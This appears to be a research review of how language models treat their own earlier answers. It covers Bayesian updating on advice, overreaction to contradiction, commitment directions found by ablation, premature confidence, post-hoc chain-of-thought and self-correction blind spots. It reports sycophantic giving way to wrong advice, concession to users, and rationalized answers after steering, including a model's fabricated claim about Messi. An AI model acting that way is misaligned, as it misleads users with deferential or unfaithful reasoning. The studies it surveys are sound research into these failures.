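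### How far should contrary advice move a model?

To judge whether a model is stubborn, we need to know how much it should have changed. Suppose it gives option B a probability of 0.8, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time says A. If B is the right answer, the adviser says A only by mistake, with probability 0.3. If A is right, the adviser says A with probability 0.7. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of B:

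$$P(B \mid \text{adviser says } A) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

Because the adviser disagreed, the model should become less confident in B but keep it as its answer. With two options, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. If the same adviser had agreed, the model's confidence in B should have risen to 0.90.

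When the model's answer was hidden, contradiction lowered Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have by this calculation, averaged over the trials. In the example, confidence in B would fall by 0.43 instead of 0.17, leaving it at 0.37, and the model would switch to A. The average is only a rough guide because the ratio is undefined when an adviser is 50 percent accurate and should cause no change. Agreement moved Gemma's confidence only about 1.1 times as much as it should have. With the answer visible, contradiction still had twice the effect it should have had, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer.

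The problem is clearest with the 50 percent adviser, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two options. When Gemma's answer was hidden and its initial confidence was below 0.77, it still switched to this adviser's answer more than half the time. With advisers that were 60 and 70 percent accurate, it did so at confidence levels up to 0.92 and 0.96, respectively, although it should have switched only below 0.6 and 0.7.

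Gemma gave way further than the advice warranted. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this is more than simple sycophancy, which they expect would make a model overreact equally to advice that agrees with it and advice that disagrees. But giving way too far to disagreement is sycophancy whether or not the model also overreacts to agreement. They suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but they did not test this.

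The next table gives the average difference between Gemma's final confidence in its first choice and the ideal value. Positive numbers mean Gemma was too confident.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agreement | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Contradiction | −0.300 | 0.086 |

Hiding the answer removed the overconfidence that Gemma showed without advice, but Gemma still abandoned its answer far too readily when contradicted. With the answer visible, the two biases mostly canceled out, so the small average error of 0.086 is not evidence of good judgment. The balance between the biases also depends on the model. Under contradiction with the answer visible, the average error was 0.007 for the larger Gemma model and −0.250 for GPT-4o.

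The preprint doesn't report correction and subversion rates, but its design limits what the final accuracy could have been. On a two-option question, an adviser who always contradicts the model is right only when the model is wrong, which here was about 25 times in 100. With hidden answers, Gemma changed 85 of every 100 answers when contradicted, and at least 60 of those must have been right before the change. Its final accuracy was therefore at most about 40 percent. With visible answers, it could have been between 36 and 86 percent.

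These figures make hiding the model's earlier answer look worse than it would be with accurately described advice. The prompt claimed accuracies of 50 to 100 percent for advice that was right a quarter of the time, so even an ideal reasoner who believed the prompt would have changed many correct answers to wrong ones. The experiment measures how models respond to a stated accuracy rate, but it can't show which condition leads to better answers when the stated rate is true.

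### Is a past answer evidence?

Kumaran and colleagues call the bias irrational because the model becomes more confident without learning anything new. One could object that the model doesn't remember its first attempt, so seeing its earlier answer does give it new information. A person who finds an old note in their own handwriting may reasonably trust it, especially if they have forgotten the problem and suspect that they once worked it out properly. Kumaran and colleagues also mention a theory that people use their past choices as a stand-in for the evidence behind them.

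How much such a note is worth depends on how it came about. In the latitude test, Gemma's answer was a single letter, drawn at random according to the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model gives B a probability *q* after reading the question. The program then draws B with probability *q*, whether or not B is the right answer, so the evidence that the draw provides is

$$\frac{P(\text{draws } B \mid B \text{ is right},\, q)}{P(\text{draws } B \mid B \text{ is wrong},\, q)} = \frac{q}{q} = 1$$

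A ratio of 1 means the old answer gives no evidence to a reader who already knows *q*. In the second turn, the model can reread the question and arrive at roughly the same *q*. Small differences between the prompts can shift *q*, in which case the old answer adds a little information about the first reading.

Gemma gave it far more weight than that. For a model that starts at 0.75, a rise of 0.21 moves the odds from 3 to 1 to 24 to 1. An independent adviser's agreement would justify that jump only if the adviser were about 89 percent accurate, but Gemma was right only about 75 percent of the time.

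In the authorship control, Gemma held on to its own answer and gave the other model's answer no detectable weight. This makes its behavior harder to defend, because a different model of similar size may have learned things that Gemma did not, so the other model's answer should usually be better evidence than a repeat of Gemma's own. The warning about unknown accuracy may explain why Gemma ignored the other model, but Gemma had no information about its own accuracy either.

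*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) finds that a model's earlier "Yes" or "No" shifts its answer to the next question, although a past answer to a different question is usually weaker evidence still. The paper traces most of this shift to a direction in the model's internal activity.

The objection is stronger when the model reasoned at length before answering and the software then deleted the reasoning, because the answer may be all that remains of thousands of tokens of work. If the second attempt is only a quick look, the model should trust the first, which might justify some of o1-preview's tendency to keep visible answers. But o1-preview could also reason again in the second turn, and two equally careful attempts that disagree should get equal weight. A bare "b" also doesn't show whether the model guessed or reasoned carefully. A short record of how the model reached the answer would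 help it decide how much weight to give that answer.

### When the reasoning is visible too

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison on a 2026 model. It tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, with its long reasoning mode turned off, on four-option exam questions. The model first explained its answer in two to four sentences, then read a note in which "another participant" named an option, sometimes with an argument. The most useful results come from 100 questions on which the model's answers were not firmly settled. It had answered each of these correctly in only three to five of seven trial runs.

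The table shows how often the model's answer went from right to wrong after a wrong note, and from wrong to right after a correct one.

| Note | No earlier solution in view | Own earlier solution in view |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no argument | 27.6% became wrong | 1.9% became wrong |
| Wrong, with a false argument | 40.2% became wrong | 20.5% became wrong |
| Correct, no argument | 80.2% became right | 23.3% became right |
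| Correct, with a true argument | 95.0% became right | 71.4% became right |

Seeing the earlier solution made both right and wrong answers less likely to change. Some answers change on a second attempt even without a note, and wrong answers did so less often when the earlier solution was visible. After adjusting for this, Ni finds that the visible solution reduced the effect of a correct note without an argument by 40 percentage points. The smaller reduction for a correct note with an argument was no longer statistically reliable. Filler text of the same length as the solution did not detectably reduce changes, so the added length alone does not explain the result.

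Whether showing the model its old solution improves final accuracy depends on how often the first answer is right. Suppose that a note contradicts every first answer, and that the note is correct whenever the answer is wrong. When the notes give no argument, showing the old solution saves about 26 of every 100 right answers but prevents 57 of every 100 corrections, so it improves accuracy only if more than 69 percent of first answers are right. When the notes include arguments, the threshold falls to about 55 percent. These thresholds come from questions the model was uncertain about, and would be different for easier ones.

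Ni's result on authorship seems to contradict Kumaran and colleagues. The same worked solution protected right answers almost as well when the prompt attributed it to another participant as when it was attributed to the model. It reduced the effect of a bare wrong note by 22.2 points when attributed to another participant and by 22.3 when attributed to the model. For a false argument, the reductions were 15.8 and 16.3 points. Ni cannot rule out a difference of five points, but most of the protection clearly did not depend on attributing the solution to the model.

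The most likely explanation is that Ni's solutions included reasons. A worked solution can persuade a reader regardless of who wrote it, but a bare letter gives the reader little reason to accept it apart from its source. Consistent with this, the model's own bare answer protected it about as well as the full solution against a note without an argument, but 8.8 points less well against a false argument. Ni also cites Huang (2026), in which a planted derivation protected a correct answer but a bare value did not.

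The test does not settle whether it matters who wrote the earlier answer, for two reasons. The condition most like the latitude control, a bare answer from another participant, produced so many unfinished replies that Ni draws no conclusion from it. Also, every prompt that contained an earlier solution asked whether the model wanted to "keep or change your answer", even when the solution was attributed to someone else, so the model may have treated that solution as its own because of the wording.

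It is uncertain how far either experiment applies to today's strongest models. Both used multiple-choice questions and invented advisers, and neither tested a recent model that reasons at length. Models also differ greatly in how easily they change their answers under pressure. Ni cites a comparison by Kumar and Chopra (2026) in which a note claiming a "verified source" overturned 45 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers, but less than 1 percent of those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hiding the earlier answer is unlikely to make a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro as easy to sway as Gemma 3 unless seeing that answer accounts for most of its resistance, which neither experiment tested.

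## What in the model ties later answers to earlier ones?

The experiments so far changed the text in a model's context and recorded the next answer, so they show that an earlier answer affects the next one, but not how. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also record and alter the numbers a model computes to produce each token. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Marcus Armstrong did this for 22 models to trace how an earlier Yes or No shifts the next answer. Other experiments suggest that a model often leans toward an answer before it has written one, and hiding the written answer cannot remove that leaning.

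### A single changed word

Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions for each of 120 subjects, including chess, tomatoes, penguins and lawyers. The questions about chess are whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, or dangerous.

Each test is a short conversation. An instruction before the first message, called the system prompt, tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. The user asks one question, the program inserts "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and the user asks a different question about the same subject. Taking the questions in every possible order gives 3,600 pairs. The "Yes" and "No" versions of a conversation differ by one token, so any difference in what the model does next must come from that token.

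Armstrong measured the second answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. The coupling between two questions is the difference that the first answer makes:

$$\ell = \log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}, \qquad \kappa = \ell_{\text{after Yes}} - \ell_{\text{after No}}$$

Suppose a model has a 73 percent chance of answering Yes to the second question after an earlier Yes, and a 50 percent chance after an earlier No. The log-odds are about 1 and 0, so the coupling, which is the difference between them, is about 1. The coupling is positive when an earlier Yes makes a later Yes more likely, and negative when it makes a later Yes less likely. In 21 of the 22 models, changing the first answer moved the chance of Yes on the second question up or down by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it moved by 71 points.

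### From a word to a direction

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The updates come from two kinds of component (*How LLMs Are Persuaded*, 2026). Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while small networks called MLPs process each token separately. After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's list.

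A list of numbers can also describe a point in space, and the step from one point to another has a direction. Armstrong recorded the residual stream at the inserted answer, once with Yes and once with No, and subtracted one from the other. He calls the result the question's commitment direction, though it measures only the internal difference between having just answered Yes and having just answered No.

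The more alike the directions for two questions were, the more positive the coupling tended to be. The rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model (0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ordering). Part of this could arise because similar questions get similar answers, but a correlation of 0.27 to 0.68 remained after Armstrong adjusted for the wording of the questions and the model's state just before it answered. The relation was weaker when the model was less than 90 percent sure of its second answer, which is when an earlier word could most easily change the outcome.

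A correlation doesn't show that the model uses these directions, so Armstrong also removed them. He averaged the directions in each model into one shared direction, and then reset the residual stream along it, a procedure known as ablation:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot g - m)\,g$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one token, $g$ is the shared direction, $h \cdot g$ is the component of the stream along that direction, and $m$ is the average of that component in ordinary text. The ablation leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. Armstrong applied it at every token across a band of layers. At most 15 percent of the coupling remained in any model overall, and at most 17 percent remained in any group when questions were grouped by the model's confidence. Ablating a random direction left 75 percent or more. One direction therefore accounts for most of the coupling, both on questions about chess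 and on questions about lawyers.

The ablation also damaged the models' general performance. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by at most 9 percent in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, which are text predictors trained further to act as assistants. In Gemma-2-27B it rose to 15 times its normal value, and the model lost 23 points on MMLU. Most of this harm came from altering the first token of the text, which many models attend to heavily whatever it is. When Armstrong left that token alone, perplexity rose by at most 1.3 percent in 18 of the 19 models and by 10 percent in Gemma-2-27B.

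Even then, the ablation changed answers to questions asked on their own, with no earlier answer in the conversation. Three small models kept the same Yes or No on only 60 to 78 percent of these questions. The direction must therefore also carry part of a model's general leaning toward Yes or No, so we should not think of it as a part of the model that exists to keep answers consistent.

### How a Yes can lead to a No

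In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had positive coupling. Sometimes this is reasonable, since someone who has called a tomato a fruit has a reason to deny that it is a vegetable. The shared direction encodes that the model said Yes, and this information can make the model more or less likely to say Yes to the next question.

To separate the two steps, Armstrong took the conversation in which the first answer was No, added a fixed amount of the shared direction, and checked which way the second answer shifted. This shift predicted the coupling well in most models. The strength of the first question's signal along the direction predicted very little, so the sign of the effect depends mainly on the second question.

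Good sense can't be the whole explanation, though, because the sign of the effect differs between models even though the logical relation between two questions is the same for all of them. The table compares three base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions. The last column gives the share of questions for which the added step moved the answer toward No.

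| Model | Average change in chance of Yes | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions moved toward No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 9 points | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 9 points | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 7 points | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 17 points | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B, later tuned release | 17 points | 12% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 15 points | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 9 points | 48% | 49% |

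The system prompt can matter even more. When Armstrong told the later Qwen3-4B release that it was a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12 to 81 percent. The ten attention heads that had contributed most to the coupling now reduced it. In five other models, the share changed much less, by −3 to +17 points.

The effect is also spread across more attention heads in larger models. Ten heads accounted for all of the coupling in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28 to 40 percent of it in the two largest, which have 70 billion parameters or more. Disabling a few heads would therefore not remove the effect from a large model.

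### Consistency without a challenge

None of this shows a model defending an error, because the second question never asks the model to reconsider its first answer, and many of the questions, such as whether most politicians are honest, have no agreed answer. Coupling could be the same whether a model stood by every mistake or withdrew each one on request. The measure also compares a visible Yes with a visible No, not with a hidden answer, so it does not capture the commitment effect itself.

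The answers were single words that the program inserted, and Armstrong turned off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. A model that reasons before the second answer might answer the question from scratch, or it might use its earlier answer as a premise. The program also always put the inserted answer in the model's own turn. A "Yes" from the user might leave the same trace in the residual stream, and then "commitment" would be the wrong word for that trace.

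### Where the tendency might come from

The training text may tie later answers to earlier ones. Writers seldom contradict themselves within a few lines, so a model that has learned to predict their text may assign a higher probability to a compatible statement after a Yes. The base models support this account, because they showed mostly positive coupling before anyone had trained them to act as assistants. It also fits what happened when Sinha and colleagues filled running totals with errors, since the models continued the pattern even though there was no reason to defend it. But neither experiment measures how often training text contradicts itself. A direct test would train two models on texts that differ only in that respect.

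Role labels may also contribute, since a model may learn to give special weight to messages marked as the assistant's. In the latitude experiment, attributing the answer to another model removed the effect, although Ni found no such difference with worked solutions. Models also often find errors more readily in someone else's turn, as the next section describes. But an assistant label can mean little to a model not trained as an assistant, so labels are unlikely to be the only cause of the coupling in base models. Moving the inserted Yes from the assistant's turn to the user's would show how much the labels add.

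Alternatively, developers might prefer replies that agree with what the assistant said before, and so train the model to produce them in post-training. The table offers little support for this. Instruction tuning made the average effect larger in Qwen3-4B, left it unchanged in Qwen2.5-7B and made it smaller in Mistral-7B, and positive coupling became less common in all three. The system prompt comparison slightly supports the explanation, since the assistant prompt made positive coupling more common in five of six models. Neither comparison includes a user who disputes an answer, which is when this training should matter most.

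These causes can operate together. Training text is currently the best-supported explanation for why the tendency exists, and labels may explain why it is sometimes stronger for the model's own words. The evidence that models were rewarded for steadiness is the weakest, especially since several tuned models gave way easily when contradicted.

A model's own earlier words may also play a part when it gives in to a user. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examined conversations in which a user disputes the model's first answer and the model concedes. The heads most closely linked to sycophancy paid little attention to the start of the conversation. They focused on the user's disagreement and on the model's own phrase of concession, such as "You are absolutely right". Altering the output of these heads made the model give in less often. When a model abandons its first answer,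 it may therefore be partly committing to the concession it has just written. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* also traces outside persuasion to a small set of heads, in the middle layers, whereas the coupling in large models involves many heads.

### Answers that form before the model writes them

Hiding an earlier answer can help only if the written answer itself holds the model to its error. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured when a model's preference settles within a single reply. They asked a small Qwen3 model whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it fill in five lines of working that ended with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". In another version, the model compared two sums. Before each token, the researchers computed how probable each ending would be if the model had to write one immediately. They counted the preference as settled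 from the first point where the eventual answer had at least an 88 percent share of the probability and never again fell behind the other answer.

On average, it settled 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, in replies where the answer came after 37 to 54 tokens. In a repeat with tightly controlled formatting, the lead shrank to between 3.5 and 14 tokens. In the standard template, the model writes "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, so a lead of three or four tokens may be only the distance between that word and the verdict.

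An early preference also doesn't reliably predict the model's answer. On the sums, a rule that stopped at the first strong preference to last for three tokens predicted the final answer only about 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The preference often switched several times before it settled, and it sometimes settled on an error. In eight wrong replies to the comparison task, it did so an average of 19 tokens before the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues don't claim that the text after that point is rationalization. When they intervened on the model's internal state to change the preference, it moved slightly, but the written answer never changed.

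Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to change its answer, but often the answer stays the same. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped Qwen3-4B after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. Its answer changed in only 32 percent of cases, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. These figures include tasks in which the model only had to choose a tool, where its answer almost never changed. Some of the later text was useful, since stopping early saved about 500 tokens per question but lowered accuracy by about 2 percent.

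### Premature confidence

*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to test whether early answers are associated with bad reasoning. The researchers cut each piece of reasoning at eleven points, from 0 to 100 percent of its length, and had the model answer several times from each point. They measured the model's confidence at each point as the share of these answers that matched the final one. When confidence rises steadily, the reasoning seems to be contributing to the answer. They use the term "premature confidence" for cases with little upward trend, usually because confidence is high from the start.

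A separate OpenAI model, o3-mini, then counted logical flaws in the reasoning of two models with 32 billion parameters.

| Questions | Flaws per answer, premature confidence | Flaws per answer, rising confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

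The gap is large on common-sense questions and small on two of the harder sets. It persists among correct answers, so the model's errors don't fully explain it. But the count depends on o3-mini's judgment, and Gai and colleagues' main example casts some doubt on that judgment. The question asks which idea James would not like. The model reasons that he would probably favor option D, and answers A. Gai and colleagues say this answer contradicts the reasoning, but James liking D is a good reason not to choose it.

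Their training experiments are better evidence that early commitment does harm. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 936 from 467, 55 and 524 by computing (467 + 524) − 55. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result, solved 19.1 percent of the harder problems. When the researchers also penalized early confidence and rewarded progress toward the right answer, models solved 61.1 percent. With the penalty on correct solutions alone, the gain was still 24 points. Ordinary training also produced some models that skipped the reasoning and wrote only the equation. When told to write out its thinking, one of these got 59 percent right, compared with 98 percent for a model that had kept reasoning throughout training.

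Premature confidence can also arise before reinforcement learning. Among base Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, it grew with model size on chemistry questions. This may simply be because larger models can answer more of the questions correctly from the outset, in which case their early confidence is justified. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct results can then strengthen the habit on problems that do need working out.

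### When the error would return anyway

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether they could predict five small models' final answers from the residual stream before the models wrote any reasoning. A simple probe predicted the answers almost perfectly on questions about anachronisms and social conduct, but did much worse on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most. When the researchers pushed the residual stream toward the opposite answer during the reasoning, the models often changed their conclusions. One model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

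This resembles the false factors that GPT-4 gave for a prime number, except that no written verdict came first. However, the push continued through the whole reply, so the result doesn't show what an early leaning does by itself. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report a similar effect on decisions about whether to use a tool. Pushing the model's internal state reversed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the reversal in the reasoning that followed.

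Cox and colleagues also edited the written reasoning. Replacing it with three dots changed no more than 20 percent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need it. Replacing it with reasoning for the wrong answer had a much larger effect, and on the questions about anachronisms it changed more than half of the answers in every model. So the same model can have an answer before it writes anything and still change it because of text in its context. An error may persist because of that early answer or because of the text, and hiding the text can remove only the second cause.

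That limits how much hiding a model's earlier answers can achieve. If a model would repeat 70 of 100 wrong answers on a fresh attempt, and 85 if it could see them, hiding them prevents only 15 repetitions, and some of those 15 answers may be replaced by different wrong ones. The share that a model would repeat anyway may be high in practice. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's answers and gave it no advice, it repeated about 88 percent of them, counting both right and wrong answers.

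Asking the same question several times in new sessions gives an estimate of the share for a particular model. If the answers vary, the old answer may have been keeping the model from correcting itself. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, it needs something that neither its parameters nor a cleaned-up context contains, such as the result of a calculation or an argument from a different model.

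## Do models find more errors in their work when it is not presented as theirs?

Researchers can keep a model's earlier answer in view but present it as someone else's, which is a milder change than hiding it. They can either move the answer into another role or give it to a new session to review. Moving it into another role makes many models much more likely to point out an error that researchers have planted. There is much weaker evidence that either method helps with a model's real mistakes.

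Interest in the question grew out of disappointing results in 2023 and 2024, two of which *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) summarizes. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models couldn't correct their own reasoning without feedback from outside the model, such as the result of running a program, and that trying to do so sometimes made their answers worse. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues (2024) found no successful self-correction using feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. These results left open whether the models lacked the knowledge to correct themselves or had it but didn't use it.

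### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same wrong text either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model could then continue, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model stops without comment when the 3 is in its own reply, but objects and gives 2 when the 3 comes from the user.

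Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

On grade school mathematics, for example, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2 percent of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9 percent when it was in the model's own reply. This gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97 percent, where zero would mean that the position of the error made no difference.

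The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. It was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often, on average, the 14 open models reached the right answer. The last column gives the rate when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply.

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Error in own reply, then "Wait" |
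|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 grade school problems with an inserted error | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 problems with errors from model-written solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models could correct most of these errors. But the two conditions differ in more than the apparent author. A user's message requires an answer, whereas a reply that already contains one looks finished, so the model can end it there. Nobody asks the model to check anything in either condition. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of role from that of position in the conversation, and makes claims only about "conversational role", not authorship.

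### Planted errors and the model's own

Tsui deliberately plants errors that the model may never make itself, so that it has the knowledge to correct them. This makes the test unrepresentative, because a model may repeat its own mistake on a fresh attempt, and would then miss it under any label. As Tsui points out, the 64.5 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often models overlook correctable errors in ordinary use.

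Tsui took wrong solutions that three small models had produced and showed them to the same models as the user's work. The models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them, depending on the model and the set of problems. Some of the problems were very hard, but after Tsui removed the two hardest sources from one set, the models still corrected no more than 12.5 percent.

Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. They are a poor measure of the label's effect, because the test included only errors that the model had left uncorrected in its own reply, which sets the comparison rate at zero. Showing the errors as the user's also gave the model a second attempt, and it might have corrected some of them on that attempt even if they had still been presented as its own. The samples were small, with 76 to 274 errors each, and one result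 was 5.3 percent with a margin of error of 5.1 points.

### Why "Wait" helps

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent, even though the error was still in the model's own reply. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. Tsui calls these words correction markers. In ordinary text, "Wait" after a claim often introduces an objection, so a model is likely to continue by objecting to the claim.

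Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so this hint is always right. The results therefore can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. If this happened often, it could cancel the gain.

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to train assistants. In five sets of examples written for models that don't reason at length, the typical example had no correction markers. In two large sets of reasoning examples, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0 percent. Part of that reduction came from the model getting somewhat worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three sets of problems, but most of it came from better self-correction. On grade school problems, the model's accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent.

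Whether an error appears in the model's reply or a user's message affects the model's internal state. Tsui measured the average difference in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, taking the state after an error in the model's reply minus the state after the same error in a user's message. Subtracting three times this difference at the last token of the error raised Llama's accuracy on grade school problems from 1.9 to 25.8 percent, while a random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the internal state in this direction, so it seems to help in a different way.

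*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation. It describes how a small disturbance in the model's internal state passes from one step to the next, and summarizes this process by its spectral radius, ρ. Roughly, a disturbance grows if ρ is above 1 and dies out if ρ is below 1. The paper claims that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a marker works if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

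The only reported tests appear to be their own, and there are reasons to doubt them. One table gives an average blind spot of 64.5 percent for four models, but the rates for the same models in another table average about 36 percent. The threshold for markers is zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1, so it excludes no marker in the cases where the blind spot is supposed to occur. The proof also assumes that an error the model generates behaves differently from one in the prompt, but in Tsui's main test a program inserted both kinds of error.

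### Models that reason first

Most reasoning models in Tsui's tests had a small blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply. Qwen3-32B can run with or without reasoning on the same parameters. After an error in its own reply, it reached the right answer 4.5 percent of the time without reasoning, 79.3 percent when "Wait" was added, and 89.4 percent with reasoning.

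The pattern has exceptions. On trivial questions, a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected 90.6 percent of the user's errors but only 46.2 percent of those in its own reply.

The conclusion of 2023 and 2024 is therefore out of date for many reasoning models, at least on problems like these. They can notice a planted error and recover without outside feedback at the time. They did have such feedback during training, which often rewards right answers and so favors reasoning that recovers from a mistake. These tests do not show whether the models are as good at finding mistakes they really made, on problems with no quick check.

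### Pointing out an error or fixing the answer

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, removed one weakness of Tsui's comparison by explicitly asking the model to check its reasoning. They inserted a wrong claim into the reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept only problems on which the model did not correct it unprompted. They then asked the model to identify and correct any wrong intermediate result. In the other conditions, they first repeated the claim as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory.

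The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and task, with about 30 problems each. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the tested models, judged whether each reply explicitly rejected the claim. In ten combinations, the rejection rate rose significantly under at least one outside label, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 53.3 percent of wrong claims in its own reasoning and 93.3 percent when a copy was labeled as coming from a user or from memory. DeepSeek-R1 rejected every claim under every label, though with only 10 to 13 problems per condition.

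Setting the claim apart, which may draw attention to it, explains some of the increase from the second copy, but the role given to the copy explains more. When the researchers repeated the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, the rate rose by 6.7 points. It rose by 16.7 points when they put the copy in plain brackets with no role, and by 53.3 points when they labeled it as memory.

But the final answers hardly improved. The models had often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one, so labeling the work as someone else's mostly made them report an error they were already working around. This is useful mainly to someone who needs to find the faulty step, rather than just get the right answer.

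In another test, the label seemed to affect the answer strongly. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had originally solved, a false claim in its own reasoning ended up in the final answer 83 percent of the time. When the same claim came from an outside source, this happened at most 3.3 percent of the time, or 70 percent if the prompt told the model to trust the source without checking. The claims were all false, so these tests can't show whether the model would dismiss true ones as readily.

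### Review in a new session

Users often want a model to check a finished document or program. Song proposes doing this in a new session that contains only the work and a request to review it. The March 2026 experiment used 30 pieces that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, making 150 in all. For example, one function counted Saturdays as business days, and one script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

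The same model reviewed every piece three times in each of four conditions, for 360 reviews. Song later excluded one run of 30 reviews. In the table, recall is the share of planted errors that the model found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Song calculated it for each review and then averaged the results.

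| Review | Recall | Precision | Unmatched findings per review | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, once | 28.3% | 26.2% | 4.2 | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 4.4 | 21.7% |
| New session, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 3.2 | 23.8% |
| New session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 3.1 | 28.6% |

Reviewing in a new session didn't uncover more errors than a single review in the original session. It produced about one fewer unmatched finding per review, but the difference in F1 was not significant (p = 0.26). F1 was significantly higher only when compared with a second review in the original session (p = 0.004).

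The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives, based on the first of the three runs. Song later found that 92 percent of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had written them, so he excluded the run. With that run included, all three advantages would have been significant. The remaining runs also varied widely. The new session scored 37.2 percent in the first run but 23.7 percent in the third, when the repeated review scored 23.9 percent.

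The second reviews contained about as many findings as the first (5.5 against 5.6), but fewer of them matched planted errors. Song suggests that a model asked to look again adds noise, though the number of findings did not rise. The model could see its first list, so it may have avoided repeating findings from it, and the scoring would count any planted errors it left out as missed.

The count of false alarms is also uncertain, because a finding that matches no planted flaw may still be a real one. The matching program could also give credit for a finding that named the right line but described the wrong problem.

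### What a new session changes

Starting a new session removes the sign that the model wrote the work, along with the conversation that produced it. It also shortens the context, from over 50,000 tokens to about 5,000 by Song's estimate for ordinary use. The main comparison changes all of these at once, so it can't show which one matters. Language could also have affected the comparison, because many of the new-session reviews were in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean, while the matching program compared keywords with a Korean answer key.

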